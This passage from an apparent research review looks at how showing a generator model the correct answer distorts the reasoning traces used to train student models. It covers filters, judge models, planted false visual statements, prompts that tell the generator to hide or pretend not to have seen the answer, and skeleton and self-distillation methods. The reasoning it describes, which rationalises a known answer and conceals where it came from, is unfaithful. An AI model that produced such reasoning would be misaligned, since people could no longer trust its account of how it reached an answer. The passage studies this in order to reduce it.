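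| Training questions | Answer and boxes checked | Only answer checked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23.9 | 17.9 |
| 32 | 27.4 | 21.0 |
| 128 | 33.9 | 23.6 |

With eight questions, training on traces that passed only the final-answer filter lowered the model's score below the 19.6% it had before training. With 32 questions, training on such traces also did worse than distillation, which scored 24.1%.

The researchers examined ChartQA traces by hand to see why. When the pipeline checked just the answer, only 33 of 64 traces were accurate, compared with 49 of Llama's 64 original traces. With the box check, 57 of 64 were accurate in a set with one trace per question, and 162 of 192 in a set with three. False visual claims that pass the final-answer filter can therefore be common enough to cancel the benefit of training, at least for a weak model with little data.

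The box check also misses some errors. It covers only facts that have a box, and it confirms that a number appears in the image but not that it belongs to the right item. A trace could list 25 loans for Monday but point to the 25 printed above Wednesday's bar. In one of the finished traces Xia and colleagues print, the model gives Canada's share in a pie chart as a list of box coordinates, adds it to Botswana's and still reaches the correct answer.

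Lines and icons are also hard to box and describe, so the method works mainly for images full of text and numbers. If the library chart had a scale at the side and no printed values, a crop of one bar would leave out the scale needed to read it.

### When the judge misreads the image

A judge model can check claims about colours, shapes and positions as well as printed text, but only if it reads the image correctly. Suppose a generator misreads 10% of bars. If the judge makes the same mistake on one in ten of those bars, 1% of all readings will be false and still pass, and if it does so on half of them, 5% will.

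Uppaal and colleagues had models rewrite 5,532 sentences that a detector had flagged as unfaithful to the image, and 40% still failed after three attempts. They think the models lacked the visual knowledge to describe these images correctly. A judge based on the same model would probably miss many of the same errors. The box check has this weakness too, since VisCoT-7B both draws the boxes and reads them.

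Two of the researchers labelled 300 of ThinkLite-VL's traces to see how well the judges agree with people. The table shows the correlation between the judges' labels and the researchers' labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Number of unfaithful sentences | Number of perception sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.87 |
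| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The better judges could tell which sentences were about the image but were less reliable at telling which were false. Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement on unfaithful sentences ranged from 0.82 on college-level questions to 0.56 on school science. Its overall agreement rose from 0.66 to 0.69 when it was asked to describe the image first, but fell to 0.65 when it was also asked to explain its labels. The comparison uses counts per trace, so a judge that flags the wrong sentence in the right trace still appears to agree. This is a bigger problem for correcting individual sentences than for discarding whole traces.

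A model may also follow a written claim over the image. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, took questions that ten open reasoning models could each answer unaided and inserted one false visual statement at the start of the model's reasoning, such as the wrong colour for a cap. The models still had access to the image. On average, they correctly answered 50% of questions about everyday scenes, 69% of questions about charts and 78% of maths problems shown as images. With a neutral sentence in the same place, they were right at least 94% of the time.

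The models were better at rejecting the false statement when the evidence was text. For everyday scenes, replacing the image with a written description raised the average from 50% to 86%. Nearly all the models were less likely to correct the statement when it was phrased as an observation beginning "Looking at the image". A trace that sounds like careful observation may therefore be harder to check.

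These results apply most directly to pipelines where a model checks its own reasoning as it writes. A separate judge reads the trace in its prompt, and putting a false statement there instead of in the model's own reasoning helped one model and hurt another. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false statement to the user's prompt, Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy on everyday scenes rose from 17% to 64%. Gemma-4-26B, the best of the ten models at correcting its own reasoning, fell from 84% to 37%. The models were answering questions, not looking for errors in someone else's trace, so they might do better with a judge's instructions. A developer would still need to test a judge on traces with known visual errors.

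Giving the judge the correct answer may introduce another bias. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the correct answers and had it label 15,282 traces for faults including visual hallucination, lucky guesses and rationalisation. A judge told that the total is 75 may be more likely to accept readings of 25 and 50 because they add up. A manual check agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of decisions, but it covered six general reasoning behaviours in text-only traces, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o detects visual hallucinations.

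### Good traces that filters remove

A wrong label on an image, like a mislabelled click, makes the final-answer filter discard accurate traces. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, a street sign shows that Dr. Eng is a dentist, but the label gives her specialty as hearts. GPT-4o wrote that she works on teeth, even though its prompt included the label, and the filter removed the trace. The filter also removed a trace that correctly added the earnings of two films in a chart, because the label gave the earnings of a different film.

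A judge that checks every visual claim can also wrongly flag true ones, and an accurate trace with more claims is more likely to be flagged. If the judge flags 5% of true claims and the pipeline discards any trace with a flagged claim, the pipeline would lose 14% of accurate traces with three visual claims and 40% of those with ten. The remaining traces would describe the image in less detail, although the student often needs to learn detailed description.

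Telling a model to be more careful can cause more false alarms. Lyu and colleagues added the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" after the inserted statement, which helped all ten models reject false statements about everyday scenes. But when the statement was true, Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy fell to 80% on chart questions it had answered correctly without the extra sentence.

Correcting a false sentence is an alternative to discarding the trace. Uppaal and colleagues used a detector to find the first unfaithful sentence, then had the model rewrite it and continue from there. They did this while the model was answering questions, but a pipeline could do the same for training data. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's unfaithful perception rate on MMVP fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector,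 the rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet measured both rates, and it may share some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors.

A filter that rejects every false visual claim would also remove traces in which the model misreads the image, notices and corrects itself. Lyu and colleagues found such traces valuable for training. They fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B on traces that start with a false statement and then correct it against the image, without training the model to write the false statement. On new questions with a false statement inserted, its accuracy rose from 61.1% to 88.4%. Training on the same questions with traces that start with a true statement raised it only to 69.6%. For MiMo-VL-7B, training on corrections raised accuracy from 70.3% to 85.2%, while training with true statements lowered it to 58.8%.

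## Ways of showing the answer that do less harm

Filters can only choose among traces that a generator has already written, and blind sampling may produce none worth keeping for the hardest problems or for free-form chat replies. A developer who wants reasoning for such data has to use the answer somewhere, and how they use it matters a great deal.

### Changing the request

The prompt that led to the 16-point loss on MATH-500 showed Qwen3-8B the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. To separate the effects of these, Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt, varied the request, and trained a student on each new set of traces.

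| How the prompt used the answer | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Argue towards it | 78.9 |
| Derive first | 90.7 |
| Final check | 93.7 |
| Out of band | 94.3 |
| Answer not shown | 95.1 |

The derive-first prompt tells the generator to work the problem out from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. The paper only names the next two prompts and leaves their wording to its code release. Judging by their names, one lets the generator compare a finished derivation with the answer, and the other supplies the answer separately from the request to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues call both neutral.

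Deriving first recovered 11.8 of the 16.2 lost points. It also lowered the answer-first rate from 47.4% to 36.0%, about halfway to the 26.6% of blind traces. With the neutral prompts, the loss was about one point, so most of the harm came from asking for an argument for the answer rather than from showing the answer. The true loss may be nearer two points, because Lee and colleagues trained these two students with a memory-saving method, and a blind student trained the same way scored 96.2.

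However, Qwen3-8B could solve all of these problems without the answer. Given a neutral prompt, a generator can ignore the answer and solve the problem as usual, which would produce traces much like blind ones and a student much like one trained on blind traces. This doesn't work for a problem the generator can't solve, where it has to get the missing step from the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether a neutral prompt would produce sound reasoning on such problems or just more failures.

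### Removing the line that states the answer

A developer who already has answer-conditioned traces can edit them. Lee and colleagues took the 438 traces that named the answer within the first fifth and deleted from each the single line where the answer first appears, typically about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the text. Training a student on these traces gave a MATH-500 score of only 64.2 before the edit and 88.8 after it. Blind traces for the same problems gave 94.0, and the 497 answer-conditioned traces that named the answer later gave 86.2.

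The generator also had the answer when it wrote the other 98.6% of the text, so that text can't account for most of the loss. The deleted line may have taught the student to state a result before working it out, which it can only do by guessing. Deleting the line also trains the student to produce the next steps without a stated answer, as it will have to do later. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. It also compares single training runs, and the student trained on the unedited traces scored between 64.2 and 71.8 over three runs.

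The edit takes little work, but it is only possible when a program can find the answer. It would be harder to apply to code, where most answer-conditioned traces copied part of the reference solution but few did so early. A chat reply several paragraphs long usually has no single line to remove.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

Many pipelines, including those for PC Agent-E and *Recon*, forbid the generator to mention what it has seen. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) also add a word filter. They prepare small models for reinforcement learning by joining a model's own right and wrong attempts into traces that check an answer and try again. Some questions in one of their datasets were too hard for Qwen2.5-7B, so they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, told the model to pretend it hadn't seen it, and then discarded every response containing the word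 "hint".

In one of their questions, a line through one focus of the ellipse x²/25 + y²/9 = 1 meets the ellipse at P and Q, and the task is to find the perimeter of the triangle formed by P, Q and the other focus. The hint gives the answer, 20. A sound trace would explain that the distances from any point on the ellipse to the two foci add up to 10, so the distances for P and Q, which make up the perimeter, add up to 20. A bad trace might just subtract 5 from 25. Neither trace contains the word "hint", so the filter would keep both.

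The prompt also suggests what to write instead of mentioning the hint: "However, this does not feel right... maybe I should try again". A generator that follows this advice expresses doubt because its result disagrees with the hint. The student will have to find its mistakes from the working alone, and such a trace doesn't show it how to do that. After reinforcement learning, the *SkillFactory* model averaged 42.1% on four maths and science benchmarks, compared with 38.0% for reinforcement learning alone. The training data mixed hinted and unhinted attempts, so the gain is little evidence about the effect of the hints.

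Peng and colleagues tested the prohibition by comparing three prompts. In the plain one, they ask for a solution and then an explanation of how to reach it. In the second, they say three times that the explanation must not reveal or hint at anything in the solution. In the third, they forbid any sign that the model has "peeked" and threaten punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". The table shows the anchoring scores, on the same scale as before (0 for the average of blind traces, 50 for the median of the four methods).

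| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Hiding the answer removed only a few of the answer's words from the traces, and the answer's effect on the model's next-token predictions grew. Seeing the answer reduced the entropy by 0.347 per token in the original units, up from 0.315. The divergence between the model's full predictions with and without the answer also rose, from 0.961 to 0.998.

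For the question about which planet has the shortest day, a model that must not write "Jupiter" might write "the largest planet". The phrase shares no word with the answer, but the model would be unlikely to write it unless it had been shown the answer and barred from naming it.

Peng and colleagues compare this with thought suppression in people. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that someone told not to think of a white bear has to keep checking for the thought, which brings the bear to mind. A model told to hide an answer might likewise have to keep track of it while choosing each word. Peng and colleagues present this interpretation as a hypothesis and leave testing it to later work. They suggest checking whether such prompts make the model attend more to the answer, and whether the answer becomes easier to read from its internal activations.

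The effect also needs to be confirmed before anyone tries to explain it. In a repeat of the analysis with Qwen3-8B, the trajectory score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and slightly more traces fell in the low-anchoring Reason zone than with the plain prompt. An older version of the entropy measure had also shown an increase, but it mostly disappeared when the measure was recalculated against blind traces.

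Student models trained on the suppressed traces had mixed results. With the threatening prompt, Qwen3-8B's score on ArenaHard rose from 50.8 to 52.8. Its score on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions over several turns, fell from 38.2 to 33.0, a drop of about 14 of the 273 conversations. MultiChallenge scores fell for all four student models that Peng and colleagues trained.

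### Writing a skeleton first

Their own method gives the generator something to write rather than something to avoid. It has two stages, and the answer is visible in both.

1. The generator writes a skeleton, usually of 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight labels, such as "plan", "retrieve", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description of what to do without the result ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5").
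2. The generator then writes the full trace, with one paragraph for each step of the skeleton.

For the planet question, a skeleton might be to retrieve the planets' rotation times, compare them and check the closest rival. These steps would suit any answer, and they include the comparison that was missing from the earlier trace before it named Jupiter.

As the table shows, skeletons lowered all three anchoring scores. The share of traces in the Reason zone rose from 38.0% to 54.8%. But seeing the answer still reduced entropy by 0.228 per token, about ten times the reduction for blind traces.

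Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the skeleton can reveal. Each label is one of eight, so it carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and a skeleton with n steps carries at most

3n + (whatever the descriptions reveal) + (whatever the number of steps reveals).

The labels in a ten-step skeleton can therefore carry up to 30 bits. That is very little compared with a long chat reply, but it is more than enough to encode an AIME answer, which is one of 1,000 whole numbers and takes only about 10 bits. The limit also doesn't apply to the second stage, where the generator can still copy from the answer. For problems with short answers, we need experiments to justify using skeletons.

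One of their measurements is a reason for caution with such problems. After the first tenth of a skeleton-guided trace, the log-probability of the answer had risen by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.018 for plain traces. By the end, it had risen less for skeleton-guided traces (0.111) than for plain ones (0.141). Skeletons therefore reduce the total information about the answer but reveal some of it earlier, and in maths most of the damage came from traces that gave the answer early. In a chat reply, an early plan may narrow down the answer without doing harm.

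Prompted generators sometimes leave out labels or put results in the skeleton, so Peng and colleagues also trained a generator. Qwen3-Max first wrote reasoning for a set of questions and answers. A 235-billion-parameter model divided this reasoning into labelled steps, and they fine-tuned that model on its output. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100,000 traces for the students, labelled "distilled skeleton" in the table. The columns show ArenaHard and AIME 2025 scores for two students.

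| Training traces | ArenaHard, 8B | AIME, 8B | ArenaHard, 32B | AIME, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.8 | 33.3 | 68.2 | 56.7 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.0 | 68.8 | 52.5 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.3 | 69.1 | 49.2 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 40.0 | 70.1 | 56.7 |
| Distilled skeleton | 59.5 | 44.2 | 72.0 | 59.2 |

Skeletons gave the best scores in every column, though neither student regained its AIME score from before training. Finishing the skeleton before reasoning seems to matter most. When the skeleton steps were mixed with the reasoning, the smaller student's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the 50.8 for plain traces.

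Peng and colleagues' formulas for training the student on distilled skeletons include the answer in the student's input, although the student won't have the answer at inference. If they trained it this way, part of the mismatch between training and inference remains.

For data where a strong model can write its own replies, the alternative is not to show an answer at all. Peng and colleagues' comparison of blind and answer-visible traces on 16,000 requests also covered the other prompts. The table calls the blind traces, which came with their own replies, "ordinary rollouts". In the best-of-three version, the model writes three rollouts and picks the one it judges best. These are the students' ArenaHard scores, with two different models as teacher and judge:

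| Training traces | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, answer visible | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Ordinary rollout | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Hide the answer | 45.5 | 36.9 |
| Best of three rollouts | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Skeleton | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Distilled skeleton | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Prompted skeletons beat the best of three rollouts by only 1.5 and 0.4 points. The distilled version had a much larger lead, but it also used a specially trained generator. Some of the gain may also come from the replies, since the reference replies were revised several times, while each rollout came with a first draft.

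### Deriving first and not revealing the answer

Peng and colleagues' instruction to "derive the answer first" removed most of the harm in maths, while Lee and colleagues' instruction "do not reveal the answer" raised trajectory anchoring. The two instructions sound nearly the same, and in their main text Peng and colleagues even describe theirs as a request not to reveal the answer until the end.

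The full prompts are less alike, because a derive-first trace has to end on the answer, while the suppression prompt doesn't allow the solution's content anywhere in the explanation, even at the end. The generator then has to explain how to reach a conclusion that it is not allowed to state.

The tasks also differ in whether the answer can be derived from the prompt. A maths problem determines its answer, so a capable model can follow an instruction to derive it. A request for travel advice has many good replies, so the generator has to take the content of the recorded one from the reply itself, whatever its instructions.

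Some of the conflict comes from comparing different outcomes. Lee and colleagues measured students' accuracy, and deriving first looked good compared with the most harmful request they tried. Peng and colleagues measured anchoring, using a more neutral request for comparison. When they trained four students, suppression also slightly raised each one's ArenaHard score.

Neither group tested the other's prompt. Researchers could settle the question by using both prompts on the same maths problems and chat requests, then measuring anchoring and the students' accuracy. The maths set should include problems that the generator can't solve without seeing the answer, since those are the ones for which a developer needs to show it.

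### Giving the hint partway through

Another way to limit the answer's influence is to start the generator without it. Zhang and colleagues do this in HEAL, their method for problems that Qwen3-32B solved at most once in 30 attempts.

1. Take a failed blind attempt, divide it into steps and calculate the average entropy of the model's predictions in each step.
2. In the first third of the attempt, find the step where entropy rises most, which suggests that the model has become unsure, and go back one step.
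3. Keep the text up to that point, add the correct answer to the prompt and have the model continue from there.

The model then writes the opening without seeing the answer, which makes it less likely to state the answer immediately. But the hint always comes within the first third of the attempt, so the model usually writes most of the trace after seeing the answer.

Entropy only determines where the hint goes. A separate filter looks for shortcuts, using the ratio

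R = perplexity of the step / (surprisal of the answer after the step + 0.01).

Perplexity is high when the step's wording is unexpected, and surprisal is low when the answer has become easy to predict. An ordinary step might have a perplexity of 2 and leave the answer with a surprisal of 4, for a ratio of about 0.5. If the model suddenly writes "so it must be 36", the perplexity might be 6 and the surprisal 0.05, for a ratio of 100. A trace's score is its highest ratio, excluding the last two steps, where the answer should become obvious. The filter drops the 20% of traces with the highest scores.

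A real insight can also be unexpected and make the answer obvious, so the filter will sometimes remove good reasoning. It can miss a rationalisation that moves towards the answer in small, predictable steps. An audit by GPT-5.4 found fewer invalid or shortcut-based traces after filtering, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that plausible but invalid ones may remain.

In the finished training set, 39% of the traces were answer-conditioned. Some came from continued attempts and the rest from prompts that gave the answer at the start. The students trained on the blind traces first, and two later stages added the answer-conditioned ones. The table shows average accuracy on five maths and science benchmarks. Blind sampling had the same attempt budget as HEAL.

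| Student | Untrained | Blind sampling | HEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.6 | 51.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.1 | 36.5 | 42.6 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 60.9 | 63.7 | 66.5 |

Zhang and colleagues also tested the 14-billion-parameter student with parts of the method removed. Its average was 56.1 when they placed the hint at a random point, 54.4 when they used only prompts with the answer at the start, and 54.2 without the filter. All three versions scored lower than the full method but higher than blind sampling.

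By contrast, Qwen3-8B lost accuracy when Lee and colleagues added hinted traces for the problems it had failed. Much of the difference is probably due to how well the students did before training. Qwen3-8B had little room to improve, while Qwen2.5-14B solved only about a fifth of the AIME problems. HEAL's advantage over blind sampling was also smallest for gemma-4-E4B-it, the strongest of its three students.

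*On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) also inserts the known answer only as a fallback, when every one of a teacher's several attempts without it is wrong. Otherwise, it uses the correct attempt closest to the student's own writing.

### Teachers that score and do not write

In all these methods, the model that sees the answer still writes at least part of the trace. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, leave all the writing to the student. They use two copies of one model:

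1. The student copy reads the question and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher copy, whose weights stay fixed, reads the question, a reference solution and the student's attempt. At each position it gives probabilities for the next token, but it writes nothing.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The quantity to minimise is

L = (1/N) · Σ D(p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ before n) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ before n)),

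where x is the question, y* the reference solution, ŷ the student's attempt and N its length in tokens. The sum runs over the positions n, and D measures how far the student's distribution p_S is from the teacher's distribution p_T. The attempt doesn't have to be correct, so this also works on problems that the student never solves.

Qwen3-1.7B's average on three sets of competition problems rose from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 training steps, while standard reinforcement learning reached at most 37.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 61.8% to 63.4%, slightly below the 64.0% from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered both models' scores.

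The student writes its attempts without seeing the answer, but the answer can still affect training through the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the student can't distinguish two problems, whose answers are 12 and 20. At the point where the result is stated, the teacher gives more probability to 12 in the first problem and to 20 in the second. The student can then only learn to split its probability between the two numbers.

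Now suppose the student would write "wait" 20% of the time at some point, but the teacher, which was shown the answer, would write it only 2% of the time. If this happens in both problems, the student can match the teacher's 2% rate exactly, and it learns to sound as confident as a model that was shown the answer.

Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this problem. The two copies could differ more on words of style, such as the connectives used in reasoning, than on mathematical symbols, and these words dominated the training signal. They therefore capped how much any single token could contribute, which limited the influence of style without removing it and prevented a collapse in accuracy for the smallest model. Kim and colleagues found that this kind of self-distillation could do badly on unseen competition problems, and they linked the lost accuracy to missing expressions of doubt. So the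 leakage can persist in how the student reasons, rather than as an answer stated too early.

The teacher's guidance may also fail when the student's attempt goes wrong. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports two tests of a teacher with extra information. The teacher predicted the next token correctly 78.0% and 80.4% of the time when it read the reference text, but only 3.0% and 6.5% of the time when it read the student's attempts, nearly all of which were wrong. These figures probably understate how useful the teacher was, because the tests compare each prediction with the reference token at the same position, so one extra word early in an attempt could make sensible predictions count as errors.

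How much of the solution the teacher should see is still an open question. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises later methods for always showing the teacher the complete solution without justifying that choice. *B-OPSD* (2026) replaces the solution with a model-generated brief about the problem. This prevents the answer from leaking as long as the brief doesn't contain it, but the teacher's guidance may be wrong, and on the hardest problems the teacher may do no better than the student.
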